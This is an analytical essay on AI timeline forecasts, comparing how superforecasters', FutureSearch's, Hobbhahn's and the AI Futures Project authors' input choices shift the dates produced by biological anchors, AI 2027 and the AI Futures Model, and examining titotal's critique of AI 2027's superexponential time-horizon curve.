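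The 2050 figure is Cotra's overall median rather than the model's own output, which was 2052. The difference matters little, since *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) describes the 2020 model's results as close to her all-things-considered view at the time. The same update moved her personal median to 2040. That date isn't the output of the 2020 model with its original inputs, so comparing it with the superforecasters' 2090 would add ten years to the apparent effect of their inputs.

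### What the superforecasters believed

After the tournament, FRI asked the participants directly about transformative AI. The median superforecaster gave it a 3.75% chance by 2070, though the superforecasters' inputs had produced about 35% in the biological anchors model and 53% in the Direct Approach. The experts said 16%, while their inputs had produced 65% in the Direct Approach.

The difference doesn't come from who answered. The survey had 78 superforecasters, more than twice as many as answered the questions about trends, but the results were almost the same when Hadshar used only the inputs of people who also took the survey.

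FRI thinks the superforecasters would probably have rejected the models, judging by their comments during the tournament. Some teams doubted that scaling laws would continue to hold and expected AI to need new breakthroughs. Holden Karnofsky, writing about biological anchors on Cold Takes, gives other reasons for delay that the model leaves out, such as a lack of training data for crucial tasks, or tasks that AI can't learn even from huge amounts of trial and error.

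Alternatively, the superforecasters might have accepted the equations but not Cotra's compute requirement. With their inputs, biological anchors reaches a 3.75% chance in about 2031. To delay that until 2070, the whole requirement distribution would have to move up by 39 years' growth in effective compute. At the superforecasters' rates, this is about 12 orders of magnitude if algorithmic progress never reaches its limits, and about 4 if it stops in 2031. A shift of 4 is not extreme for a distribution whose anchors range from 10^28 to 10^41 operations, but a shift of 12 would put its middle well above the evolution anchor.

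Definitions account for some of the gap. The survey used the 15% growth test for transformative AI, while biological anchors calculates only the date by which developers can afford the compute. A developer might have enough compute and still fail to build the system, or build it without causing such rapid growth. The survey also had a question about AGI, defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or cause a comparably profound transformation. The superforecasters' median for AGI by 2070 was 13%, about nine percentage points higher than for transformative AI but still far below 35% and 53%.

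The superforecasters also contradicted themselves. Their median probability that world output would grow more than 15% in any year was 3% before 2100, but 3.75% before 2070. The experts' medians were 10% and 16%, respectively. The medians could fall in this order only if some individuals gave a lower probability for 2100 than for 2070, which is impossible because the longer period includes the shorter one. In the same survey, 26% of superforecasters put the chance of AGI by 2070 at half or more, yet 38% agreed that AGI would arrive by the end of 2072.

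During the tournament, the superforecasters had answered an indirect question about AGI: whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that it exists. Their median forecast was 20.5% by 2050 and 75% by 2100. Biological anchors, run with the superforecasters' inputs, gives 20% and 60%, so the two are almost identical for 2050, but the superforecasters' own forecast is higher for 2100. Bostrom's opinion is an odd stand-in for transformative AI, and Hadshar cautions against drawing firm conclusions from the match. Unlike the survey answers, however, these forecasts were made with incentives and after months of discussion.

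Disagreement with the models or their requirements probably explains the largest part of the gap, because most of the gap remains even after accounting for the AGI definition. The contradictions are too small to explain a tenfold difference, though they suggest that 3.75% does not precisely represent anyone's beliefs. Asking the superforecasters about the compute requirement would have shown whether they disagreed with it or with the rest of the model.

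The superforecasters predicted slower trends than Cotra did, and a general scepticism about AI may have influenced those predictions. But if they had chosen their inputs to reproduce a 3.75% chance by 2070, they would have had to predict much slower trends. So their prior beliefs about dates could have affected the reruns only weakly.

Model builders also sometimes disagree with their own models. Matthew Barnett, who helped develop the Direct Approach, put the chance of transformative AI before 2043 at 47% in Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*. This implies a median several years later than the model's 2036. In a comment on that piece, Barnett said the model didn't represent his own view, partly because it leaves out outside causes of delay. His own estimate of the compute required centred on about 10^32 operations, with a standard deviation of three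 orders of magnitude.

### Individual reruns of Cotra's model

Other people have put their own values into the biological anchors model and got earlier dates than Cotra. The best documented rerun is *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022) by Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, who listed objections to Cotra's report and then changed the inputs to reflect them.

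| | Cotra | Hobbhahn's best guess | Hobbhahn's aggressive version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms halve the requirement every | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.3 to 1.6 years | 1 to 1.3 years |
| Price of compute halves every | 2.5 years | 2.8 years | 2.5 years |
| AI's computing power relative to a brain's | 10 times | 0.3 times | 0.1 times |
| Weight on the evolution anchor | 10% | 3% | 3% |
| Weight on the genome anchor | 10% | 1% | 1% |
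| Median date | 2052 | 2036 | 2032 |

Unlike the tournament reruns, this one changed the requirement. Hobbhahn argued that AI should need less computing power than a human brain because brains learn under constraints that AI systems don't have, such as limited data and energy. Lowering the estimate from 10 times a brain's computing power to 0.3 times cuts it by 1.5 OOMs. The training requirement in the neural network anchors falls by more than that, because a smaller network also needs less training data. At Cotra's growth rates, this change alone brings the date forward by more than four years. Much of the remaining change comes from faster algorithmic progress.

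Hobbhahn also published an "independent impression" with a median of 2041, but this is close to an all-things-considered forecast because Hobbhahn adjusted the anchor weights to allow for wars, pandemics and other factors outside the model. Hobbhahn advised readers to ignore the weights and look only at the final distribution. The 2036 and 2032 medians are therefore the ones to compare with Cotra's 2052.

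These inputs were not independent, because Hobbhahn chose them by going through Cotra's and deciding which were wrong. He wrote that he hadn't collected only the disagreements that shortened timelines, and that he would have published a longer forecast too. But only one of his objections, that chip prices would fall more slowly than Cotra expected, made the date later, and he withdrew it in December 2023. By then his own median was 2030 or earlier.

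Published reruns of this kind are also a selected group, because someone who checks Cotra's inputs and agrees with them has little reason to write about it. Daniel Kokotajlo went through the same spreadsheet privately and got a median of about 2030, and there may be other private attempts that were never made public.

Hadshar based her own rerun on the two sets of inputs compared in the tournament analysis. She favored Cotra's views on hardware and spending, partly because GPT-4's estimated cost had already exceeded the superforecasters' forecast for 2024, and the superforecasters' views on algorithms. Her inputs included a $650 million training run in 2025, spending that doubles every three years, and a compute requirement that halves every 1.3 to 2.3 years. They produced a 53% chance by 2050, compared with 46% for Cotra's inputs and 20% for the superforecasters'. Hadshar did not adopt 53%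 as her own forecast because she had not formed a view on the compute requirement itself.

A commenter on her post argued that this omission made the exercise little more than practice. With Cotra's other inputs unchanged, the commenter's preferred requirement gave a median of around 2030. Hadshar agreed that the requirement was more subjective and more important than the trends, but replied that the superforecasters' trends still move the date by about 40 years for anyone who accepts Cotra's requirement.

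Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) seems to make the opposite point, that the choice of anchors hardly matters. Keeping only the anchor for a brain-like network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the model's estimates. Both claims can be true. That anchor is already in the middle of the combined distribution, so removing the others narrows the distribution without moving its centre. A lower requirement does move the centre, and a panel's own estimate could too.

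## Several people's estimates in one model: AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model

The superforecasters' inputs moved two models' dates by decades, although nobody had asked them how much capability the milestone requires. Three parties estimated that quantity for the AI 2027 timelines forecast, published in April 2025, and put their estimates into the same model: Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project; Nikola Jurkovic, a part-time intern at METR; and the forecasting firm FutureSearch. Lifland's median date for the superhuman coder (SC) was 2028, Jurkovic's was 2027 and FutureSearch's was 2032.

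### From a benchmark to a superhuman coder

The "benchmarks and gaps" model starts with RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks from METR, such as making a piece of code run faster or fine-tuning a small language model. The median person scores 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight. The forecasters considered the benchmark saturated once an AI averaged 1.5 on five of the seven tasks, a score they thought was about the best a human could reach in eight hours. The best AI at the time scored about 0.6. An S-shaped curve fitted to past record scores reached 1.5 sometime in 2026.

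An AI that saturates RE-Bench still can't do an engineer's whole job, so the forecasters listed seven gaps between the benchmark and an SC. Each gap ends at a milestone strictly harder than the one before, so an AI has to cross them in order. A gap's size is the number of months it would take to cross at the 2024 rate of AI progress.

The simulation draws a size for each gap and adds them up. The draws have a correlation of 0.7, because if one gap is unexpectedly hard, the others probably are too. The simulation then converts the total from months of progress into calendar time. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that when AI saturates RE-Bench, algorithmic progress would be 5% to 60% faster than in 2024. By the time an SC arrives, Lifland expected it to be 8.5 times as fast and Jurkovic 5.5 times. In between, the pace rises exponentially with the share of the total gap that AI has crossed. This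 speedup applies to only half of AI progress, because the other half comes from more compute.

With Lifland's values, AI progress averages about twice its 2024 pace across the seven gaps, so 42.5 months of progress take about 22 calendar months. The model then makes two smaller adjustments: it slows the growth of compute and human research effort from about 2028 or 2029 if there is still no SC, and it subtracts a few weeks or months because companies have new systems before the public does.

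### Three sets of gap estimates

The table gives each party's median for each gap, in months at the 2024 rate of progress.

| Gap | What the AI has to handle | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch | FutureSearch minus Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Coding projects that take people about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 | −5.3 |
| Engineering complexity | Codebases of more than 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 | +8.0 |
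| Feedback loops | Vague instructions and no tests to check against | 6 | 3 | 18.3 | +12.3 |
| Parallel projects | Several codebases that depend on each other | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 | +0.6 |
| Specialisation | The exact projects of an AI company | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 | +0.7 |
| Cost and speed | 30 agents per human engineer, each 30 times as fast | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 | +6.6 |
| Other gaps | Whatever the list leaves out | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 | +9.2 |
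| Sum of medians | | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 | +32.1 |

The bottom row is only a guide, because the sum of the medians isn't the median of the sum. Each gap has a long upper tail. Lifland's 80% interval for feedback loops runs from 0.8 to 45 months, and a lognormal distribution with that interval has a median of 6 months but a mean of almost 21. A simulated future often includes at least one very long gap among the seven. If all of Lifland's gaps were lognormal and correlated as they are in the model, the median total would be roughly 50 months.

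The model describes most gaps with lognormal distributions, and the median of a lognormal is the geometric mean of the two ends of its 80% interval. FutureSearch's medians don't fit this rule, though Lifland's do. For example, FutureSearch's interval for feedback loops is 1.7 to 58 months, which implies a median of 9.9 months, but its stated median is 18.3. Across all seven gaps, its intervals imply medians that sum to 55 months, which is 20 months less than the sum of its stated medians. A rerun would therefore have to specify whether it used FutureSearch's medians or its intervals.

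A small separate model estimates the time horizon gap. Lifland's central values are a horizon of about 2.7 hours when AI saturates RE-Bench, a required horizon of about 90 working hours, and a doubling time of three months. Getting from 2.7 to 90 hours takes five doublings, or 15 months. The simulation, which also allows doublings to speed up or slow down, gives 18 months.

Lifland's and Jurkovic's estimates are not independent. They used the same ranges for the required horizon and the doubling time, and Jurkovic adopted Lifland's reasoning on engineering complexity and mostly agreed with it on cost and speed. By the same rough conversion as before, Jurkovic's gaps take 19 calendar months, only three fewer than Lifland's. Most of the difference between their dates probably comes from when they expected RE-Bench to be saturated. Jurkovic's 80% interval for saturation ended in November 2026,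 and Lifland's ended in January 2031.

### Where FutureSearch and Lifland disagreed

The model adds the gaps together, so the order in which an analyst swaps them doesn't affect how many months each one contributes to the total. Feedback loops account for 38% of the 32-month difference, other gaps for 29%, engineering complexity for 25%, and cost and speed for 21%. FutureSearch's smaller time horizon gap offsets about 17%.

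According to AI 2027, the forecasters had better data for time horizon and for cost and speed than for anything else, and estimated the remaining gaps "much less rigorously". Their differences on the two gaps with better data nearly cancel, leaving 1.3 months. The other five gaps contribute 30.8 months, so almost all of the net disagreement comes from the less rigorous estimates.

**Feedback loops.** RE-Bench gives an AI a score whenever it requests one, but most real projects don't. Lifland thought an AI that could already do long, difficult projects with feedback would adapt to vaguer ones fairly easily. He estimated the extra time from three guesses. The first was that taking away the AI's ability to make many attempts and keep the best would add 1 to 18 months. The second was that this would be only 5% to 50% of the way to work that is really hard to evaluate, so he scaled the range up.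 The third was that an AI that had crossed the earlier gaps would already have covered 50% to 90% of the distance, so he scaled the result down to between 10% and 50%. He asked OpenAI's o3-mini to combine the ranges, and it returned 0.8 to 45 months. The write-up gives the multiplier for scaling up as 2 to 10, but 5% to 50% implies 2 to 20. The arithmetic is sound with that correction, since treating the three ranges as independent lognormals then reproduces 0.8 to 45 exactly.

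Jurkovic tried a more empirical approach. On METR's tasks of under an hour, AI performance on the messier tasks was about 15 months behind performance on the tidier ones. On longer tasks, which Jurkovic considered more relevant, the lag was about seven months. Another calculation, from RE-Bench scores, gave 6 to 12 months. Jurkovic's final median was three months, below all of these figures, partly because training on tasks with clear scores might carry over to tasks without them.

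FutureSearch was much less confident about that. It pointed out that AI agents on RE-Bench checked their scores 25 or 37 times an hour, compared with 3.4 times for human experts, and that much of the agents' success came from adjusting initial settings until the score improved. It also expected real projects to require remembering dozens of people's changing and often unstated preferences. FutureSearch's Dan Schwarz calls this gap the biggest crux. He argues that if a task takes a person six months, researchers will need about that long to produce examples of it or check an AI's answers, so developing an AI that can do it is unlikely to take much less.

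**Other gaps.** Lifland allowed 5.5 months for unforeseen difficulties and Jurkovic allowed 3. FutureSearch allowed 14.7 months, but the reasons given in the forecast for this figure are copied from its reasons for feedback loops. Schwarz gives a different reason, communication between agents. Even when people choose the research direction, a team of agents has to decide which approach to try first, divide the work and combine the results. This overlaps with the gap for parallel projects, where FutureSearch added only two months, so some of the 14.7 months may be a general allowance for optimism in the rest of the list.

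**Engineering complexity.** Lifland treated larger codebases as a continuation of the time horizon trend. He estimated a fourfold increase in code, or two doublings at three months each, then halved the result because nothing else about the task gets harder. FutureSearch objected that the trend rested on few data points and that large changes to large codebases are a different kind of task, one that might require synthetic training examples that could be slow to develop. The two may have answered slightly different questions, because FutureSearch discussed a codebase of 100,000 lines and the published milestone has more than 500,000.

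Lifland and FutureSearch interpreted the same price data differently when estimating how long the cost and speed improvements would take. Epoch AI had found that the price of a given level of performance was falling by a median factor of 50 per year. Lifland thought the factor for agents could be anywhere from 10 to 10,000, because agents also learn to use fewer tokens. A thirtyfold cost reduction would then take between four months and a year and a half, and he widened that range further. FutureSearch gave more weight to slower price declines. It calculated 10.5 months for the cost reduction alone at a factor of 50 per year, and more than two years for cost and speed together at a factor of 10.

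In this case, FutureSearch's estimate held up better. In December 2025, Lifland added a note saying that he had made a mistake in combining speed with cost, and that correcting it, without any new evidence, would have given him 0.7 years from RE-Bench data or 1.9 years from Epoch AI's. That range, roughly 9 to 22 months, includes FutureSearch's estimate of 13.5 months but not his own of 6.9.

Schwarz reports somewhat different gaps between the two sides, such as 14 months for feedback loops and 10 for unforeseen difficulties. He uses the average of Lifland's and Jurkovic's medians for his comparison, rather than Lifland's alone.

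Despite these differences, each of FutureSearch's medians falls inside Lifland's 80% interval for the same gap, and none is more than one standard deviation from his median on a log scale. Lifland's full distribution included a substantial chance of FutureSearch's date, which a reader who looked only at his median would have missed.

### Model medians and final forecasts

| | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
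|---|---|---|---|
| Model median | 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
| Model 80% interval | 2025 to after 2050 | 2025 to 2044 | 2026 to after 2050 |
| All-things-considered median | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |
| All-things-considered 80% interval | 2026 to after 2050 | 2026 to 2040 | 2027 to after 2050 |

To the month, the model's median is December 2028 with Lifland's inputs and January 2032 with FutureSearch's. Counting from April 2025, the wait is about 1.8 times as long with FutureSearch's inputs. The superforecasters' inputs had a larger effect in the two earlier models, but those inputs replaced different quantities and came from people who had not worked with the authors.

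The medians are 37 months apart, more than the difference between the gaps would suggest. If AI speeds up research as much as Lifland expected, 74.6 months of progress take about 38 calendar months, 16 more than his 42.5 months of progress would take. The assumed slowdown in compute and research effort probably explains much of the rest. Lifland's typical simulation reaches an SC at about the time the slowdown begins, while FutureSearch's continues through it, so the slowdown delays FutureSearch's forecast more. FutureSearch may also have used a different figure for AI's contribution to research. The forecast lists multipliers for Lifland and Jurkovic but not for FutureSearch.

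All three model forecasts gave 2027 as one of the most likely single years for an SC, including FutureSearch's, despite its later date in the table. The distributions are strongly skewed, so the median can move by several years while the peak stays in about the same place.

FutureSearch moved its median later in its final forecast, to November 2033. Lifland and Jurkovic also moved their dates later, Lifland by about two years and Jurkovic by about one. *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines* (2025) lists FutureSearch's wider disagreements with the AI 2027 team. FutureSearch thought that AI companies might prioritize consumer products over automating their own research, that experiments lasting weeks or months would slow progress, and that a longer timeline would give governments more opportunity to intervene.

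In May 2025, corrections to the equations moved Lifland's model median to March 2030. The revised forecast has no new medians for Jurkovic or FutureSearch, so only the April figures compare different people's inputs under the same equations. Comparing FutureSearch's April median of 2032 with Lifland's corrected median of 2030 would understate their disagreement.

### How independent FutureSearch was

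FutureSearch co-authored the forecast. According to Schwarz, the AI Futures Project produced the method, including the list of gaps, and FutureSearch adopted it. The two roughly agreed on when AI would saturate RE-Bench, and the published interval for that date is the same for Lifland and FutureSearch. Any error in that interval would therefore shift both medians in the same direction.

The firm's forecasters had also seen at least some of the other authors' reasoning before they finished. In one comment on engineering complexity, they criticise a specific assumption about how fast AI would handle longer code and call the allowance for error around it too small. FutureSearch also used the authors' code to test different assumptions. Schwarz does not say when, so the forecasters may have known what date their inputs produced while they could still change them.

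So FutureSearch's estimates were contaminated by the standards of a blind elicitation. Contamination could help explain why the parties agreed on some points, such as the RE-Bench date, but it is unlikely to explain a difference of three years. The different estimates for feedback loops are therefore fairly good evidence that the available data were compatible with different conclusions.

FutureSearch also set one median, the time horizon gap, five months shorter than Lifland's. It would have had little reason to do that if it had simply worked backwards from a later date. But its other six medians were all longer, and a forecaster who generally believes AI progress is slower than it looks would produce much the same pattern.

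It is unclear how many forecasters contributed to FutureSearch's figures. AI 2027's summary table describes them as an aggregate of three forecasters, while the introduction to its table of gaps mentions two. Schwarz attributes the firm's later date to two full-time forecasters, two contractors and himself, and FutureSearch's page names four forecasters. The page also mentions disagreements among them, but the published figures are aggregates and don't show how large the disagreements were.

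The conclusion is much the same whether there were two forecasters or three. If individual waiting times scatter by a factor of two, as in the earlier examples, an aggregate from three people has a 95% interval of about 37 to 177 months around FutureSearch's 81. Lifland's 44 months falls inside that interval. The comparison shows that competent forecasters could put different inputs into this model and get a date three years later, but it doesn't establish what a larger group would typically choose.

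### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the benchmarks-and-gaps model with the AI Futures Model, which simulates the research process instead of using a list of gaps. The project divides the model into three stages, but the same equations apply throughout.

The first stage ends with the automated coder (AC). In the original version, the model extends METR's time horizon trend to the horizon an AC would need and estimates the effective compute needed to reach it. Before that point, a curve gives the share of coding tasks that AI can do at each level of effective compute. The company's coding output depends on that share. More coding output allows more experiments, up to the limit set by the company's computing power, and more experiments make software more efficient. That raises effective compute, so AI can do more of the coding.

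The curve levels off at 105% of tasks, because one that levelled off at 100% would approach full automation without ever reaching it. METR calls this figure somewhat arbitrary in the write-up of its simpler model. It would be hard to ask an outside panel about this parameter, since no one has experience of what 105% would mean.

The second stage adds "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions and learning from experiments. This stage ends when AI matches the best human researcher and can fully automate AI research. The third stage continues until superintelligence. If AI's research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find, each doubling of capability takes less time than the last. With Lifland's December 2025 parameters, this happened through taste alone in 38% of simulations.

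The two forecasts use different models, so their inputs are hard to compare. FutureSearch's estimate of 18.3 months for feedback loops has no equivalent in the AI Futures Model, where that difficulty would have to raise the required time horizon or slow the automation of coding. FutureSearch's forecasters would have to answer new questions to show what their views imply in the newer model.

### The same model with three authors' settings

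Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project with him, each chose their own parameters. Kokotajlo told a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog that they "have different preferred settings for various parameters". Brendan Halstead added a third set in 2026.

| | Lifland | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|
| Model median for AC, December 2025 | late 2030 | late 2029 |
| All-things-considered median, December 2025 | mid-2032 | late 2029 |
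| Updated median, spring 2026 | mid-2030 | mid-2028 |

In December 2025, Lifland's and Kokotajlo's final forecasts were about two and a half years apart, but their model medians differed by only about one year. The remaining year and a half came from Lifland's adjustment for things the model leaves out. Kokotajlo widened his distribution in both directions but kept the model's median.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives two of the parameter changes that moved the forecasts earlier. Kokotajlo and Lifland had both used a median of 5.5 months for the current doubling time of METR's time horizon. Kokotajlo reduced it to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5, because METR's revised measurements showed a faster trend and new AI systems had continued it. Ten doublings take 15 months less with Kokotajlo's new median and 10 months less with Lifland's.

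Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an AC would need, from three years to one, because he was impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. That threefold reduction means about 1.6 fewer doublings, which at four months each brings the date forward by about six months. Anyone can check the doubling time against METR's data, but the new requirement reflects one person's impression of one AI system. Another expert could have used the same system and left the requirement at three years.

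The mid-2026 update changed what the authors had to estimate. It introduced two alternatives to the time horizon for setting the AC requirement: AI company revenue and "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Each author weights the three methods, and the project describes their similar dates as somewhat encouraging. The AI Futures Project prefers uplift because it is easier to estimate the uplift that corresponds to an AC than the time horizon. It also gives a simple version of the method, in which uplift minus one grows exponentially. If U is today's uplift, U* is the uplift at AC and d is the doubling time, then

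months until AC = d × log₂((U* − 1) / (U − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 at AC, and a doubling time of five months. These give 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. The formula makes it easy to see how someone else's values would change the result.

| Change to Kokotajlo's values | Months until AC |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| Uplift today is 4, as in a survey of Anthropic employees | 13 |
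| Uplift today is 1.2, the upper figure in a METR study | 33 |
| Uplift doubles every 3.5 months, as the Anthropic surveys imply after an adjustment | 15 |
| Uplift at AC is 32, the full model's median | 25 |

Today's uplift matters most here. METR thought its own figures were too low, because people who expected AI to be useful were less willing to take part in the study. Kokotajlo thought Anthropic's employees probably overestimated their own uplift. He chose a value between the two sources' figures, and also considered a private estimate of 1.7 from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt for research work as a whole. The range from 13 to 33 months shows how much the forecast depends on which of these sources a person trusts.

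The full model, anchored to uplift, gave Kokotajlo a median of October 2027 for AC, with an 80% interval from November 2026 to May 2031, according to the AI Futures Project's forecast page in August 2026. This median is earlier than the simple formula implies, partly because uplift doubles faster in the full model as AI approaches full automation. Kokotajlo gave this method about half the weight in his overall forecast.

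With Halstead's parameters, the model gave a 70% chance of AC by January 2030 and almost 90% by January 2035. He considered this too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80% in his final forecast.

The update also lists each author's values for two research taste parameters, which mainly affect what happens after AC. The first is the rate at which AI's taste improves as effective compute grows. Lifland's median was 2.3, Halstead's 2.69 and Kokotajlo's 3. The second is how much more the best human researchers get out of an experiment than the median researcher does, which all three put between about 4 and 4.35. Lifland had raised his values from 2.1 and 3.7 after seeing unpublished results from P-Zero Research, an organisation that tests AI's research taste, and the same results influenced Halstead's values. Kokotajlo left his unchanged because they were already as high, or nearly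 as high.

A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog asked whether the forecasters were failing to persuade each other or working as independent researchers. Their parameters suggest something in between. Kokotajlo set the doubling time of uplift at five months, longer than the about 3.5 months he calculated from the surveys, partly because he deferred to Lifland and Greenblatt. The forecasters also read the same surveys and built the model together, so any agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between people who had worked separately.

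Shared assumptions can also make all the forecasters too confident. None of their parameter sets had made the speed-up that the project inferred in November 2026 look likely.

### Outside estimates for the newer model

As of early December 2026, no outside panel appears to have published its own values for the AI Futures Model's parameters. Anyone can change the parameters on the project's website, but the page immediately shows the resulting dates, so visitors can adjust them until the forecast looks right.

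The nearest equivalent is METR's simpler model. Thomas Kwa based it on the AI Futures Model, discussed parts of it with Lifland, and spent about 15 hours on the whole project. He wrote that he didn't put much weight on the exact dates because he hadn't thought much about the exact parameter values.

Kwa's write-up includes a second opinion on one parameter. He assumed that software efficiency would have to rise by a factor of between 4.5 and 67 to take AI from automating 50% of research tasks to 73%. His colleague David Rein would have started the range at 8. In Kwa's sensitivity analysis, only this parameter and the rate at which software improvements get harder moved the date much, so Rein's higher minimum would make the forecast somewhat later.

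Kwa concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalled or people deliberately slowed it. In his model, a later date requires high values for both of those parameters, including an efficiency factor above about 37. He sampled the two independently, which makes that combination rare. An outside panel might choose a higher range for either parameter, or expect the two to be high together. His result can't show how likely that is.

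## When the form of the model fixes the date

In the reruns so far, people supplied different inputs and got dates that were years or decades apart. But people can also disagree about an input by a factor of thousands and still get nearly the same date, because the equations keep the date within a narrow range. This often happened with the simpler of the two models behind AI 2027.

### Extending the time horizon trend

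The "time horizon extension" model in AI 2027 starts from 15 minutes, the 80% time horizon of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was the best public AI of early 2025. It doubles that figure repeatedly until it reaches the horizon a superhuman coder (SC) would need, then adds a median of four months to make such an AI cheap and fast enough. Like the model that FutureSearch used, it adjusts for unreleased systems and for AI's help with research, but it doesn't use that model's benchmark or seven gaps.

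Only Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic supplied inputs. Their 80% intervals are in brackets, and the long horizons are in working time, where a year is 2,000 hours.

| Input | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon at the start | 15 minutes, no uncertainty | 15 minutes, no uncertainty |
| Horizon an SC needs | 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years) | 1.5 months (16 hours to 2 years) |
| Time for the first doubling | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) |
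| Chance that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 45% | 40% |
| Chance that doubling times stay constant | 45% | 50% |
| Chance that each doubling takes 10% more time | 10% | 10% |

Lifland thought an AI able to do six months of a company's real work would probably be enough. He raised the figure to 10 years because METR's tasks come with clearer feedback than real projects, and the people timed on them are less expert and less familiar with the code than a company's own engineers. Jurkovic did not adjust for these differences.

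Their requirements therefore differ by a factor of about 80, yet both forecasters' medians fell in 2027. This may be partly because Jurkovic expected AI to help less with research, which would have delayed his date. The main reason is the superexponential case, in which each doubling takes less time than the last.

### Why the wait has a ceiling

If the first doubling takes D months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the second takes 0.9D, the third 0.9²D, and so on. The time for n doublings is the sum of a geometric series:

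t = D(1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(n−1)) = D(1 − 0.9^n) / 0.1

As n grows, 0.9^n shrinks toward zero and t approaches 10D. An unlimited number of doublings fits into that time, so with D at 4.5 months, the horizon meets any finite requirement within 45 months and becomes infinite at 45 months.

Going from 15 minutes to ten working years (20,000 hours) is an 80,000-fold increase, or about 16.3 doublings. The table compares this with other starting points and requirements. All its figures leave out the speedup from AI research, which would shorten them, and the small adjustments for cost and unreleased systems.

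| From | To | Doublings | Months if each takes 10% less time | Months if doubling times stay constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1 month | 9.3 | 28 | 42 |
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months | 10.0 | 29 | 45 |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | 16.3 | 37 | 73 |
| 15 minutes | 1,200 years | 23.2 | 41 | 104 |
| 15 nanoseconds | 10 years | 52.1 | 45 | 234 |

Lifland's interval for the requirement runs from one month to 1,200 years, a factor of about 15,000. Moving from one end to the other shifts the date by 62 months if doubling times stay constant, but by only 13 months if they shrink (the superexponential case). In the superexponential case, lowering the AI's starting point by a factor of 60 billion, to 15 nanoseconds, delays the goal by only eight months. An outside panel could therefore choose almost any requirement in that case and still appear to agree with the original forecast date.

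The date does depend on the other two numbers in the formula. Doubling D doubles every wait. The rate at which doublings shorten matters about as much, and the original model fixed it at 10% with no uncertainty.

| Each doubling takes | Months from 15 minutes to 10 years | Months to an infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 10% more time | 168 | never |
| the same time | 73 | never |
| 5% less | 51 | 90 |
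| 10% less | 37 | 45 |
| 15% less | 28 | 30 |
| 20% less | 22 | 22.5 |

The full simulation mixes all three kinds of growth, so its median shifts more with the inputs than the median of the superexponential case alone. When a Reddit user started the simulation from 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date was still mid-2026, but the median moved to 2035. Slightly less than half of the simulated futures were superexponential, so the median fell among the slower ones.

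A small change in the probabilities given to each kind of growth would have removed much of this movement. In a simplified version where only the doubling time and the kind of growth are uncertain, starting from 15 nanoseconds delays the median by about 80 months with Lifland's 45% chance of superexponential growth. If that chance is 60%, with 30% for exponential growth, the delay is only about 24 months, because the median falls among futures that have a ceiling. In this version, the most influential input is the probability a forecaster gives to superexponential growth.

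### The case against the curve

The fullest criticism came from titotal (2025), a pseudonymous computational physicist. *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* pointed out that the horizon becomes infinite at the same time whatever the starting point and the requirement. The curve could still be a good approximation over a short period, but titotal argued that such an unusual curve needs strong evidence and found very little.

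AI 2027 gave four arguments for superexponential growth. The first was that the doubling time in METR's data was 3.5 months for 2024 and 2025, compared with seven months for the whole period since 2019. titotal replied that a switch to a faster but constant rate, or a one-time boost from new training methods, would look the same. The second was that for people, the step from one-month to two-month tasks seems smaller than the step from one-day to two-day tasks. titotal doubted that this holds for AI, because AI relies on examples and tutorials, which are far more plentiful for short tasks.

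The third argument was that AI companies were releasing their systems sooner after training. titotal showed that this supports the opposite conclusion. If companies held older systems longer before release, more time passed between training one system and the next than the release dates suggest, so recent progress was slower than it looks. Lifland agreed to remove that argument. The fourth argument was that a superhuman AI should have an infinite time horizon, but AI 2027 had called this unclear.

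Past data can't determine the shape of the curve either. titotal fitted two accelerating curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's 11 data points, and they fit almost equally well. On the superexponential curve, where each doubling takes 8.4% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite by 2030. A gentler curve, which titotal calls "quadexp", gives a horizon of a few months at that date.

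titotal then drew six curves, each with a plausible story behind it, and read off when they reach the two forecasters' requirements.

| Curve | Reaches Jurkovic's 1.5 months | Reaches Lifland's 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's superexponential curve, with AI research speedups | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| Constant doubling time at the 2024–2025 rate | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
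| "Quadexp" | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| Constant doubling time at METR's long-term rate | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth that levels off at a horizon of 10 hours | never | never |

The table's rows are six curves, and its columns are values of one disputed input, the requirement. Changing the requirement moves the date by at most four years, and on the steepest curve it makes no visible difference. Changing the curve moves the date from 2026 to never. Not all of that range comes from the form of the model, because the two curves with constant doubling times use the same equation with different rates. The table shows only how much the choice of curve can matter, because titotal endorsed none of the six and didn't consider them equally likely.

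### What the authors conceded and defended

Lifland replied on the day the critique appeared. He accepted several mistakes and paid titotal $500 for finding them, but doubted that correcting them would change the overall median much. He later edited his reply to say that it might. The AI 2027 team gave a longer reply near the end of 2025.

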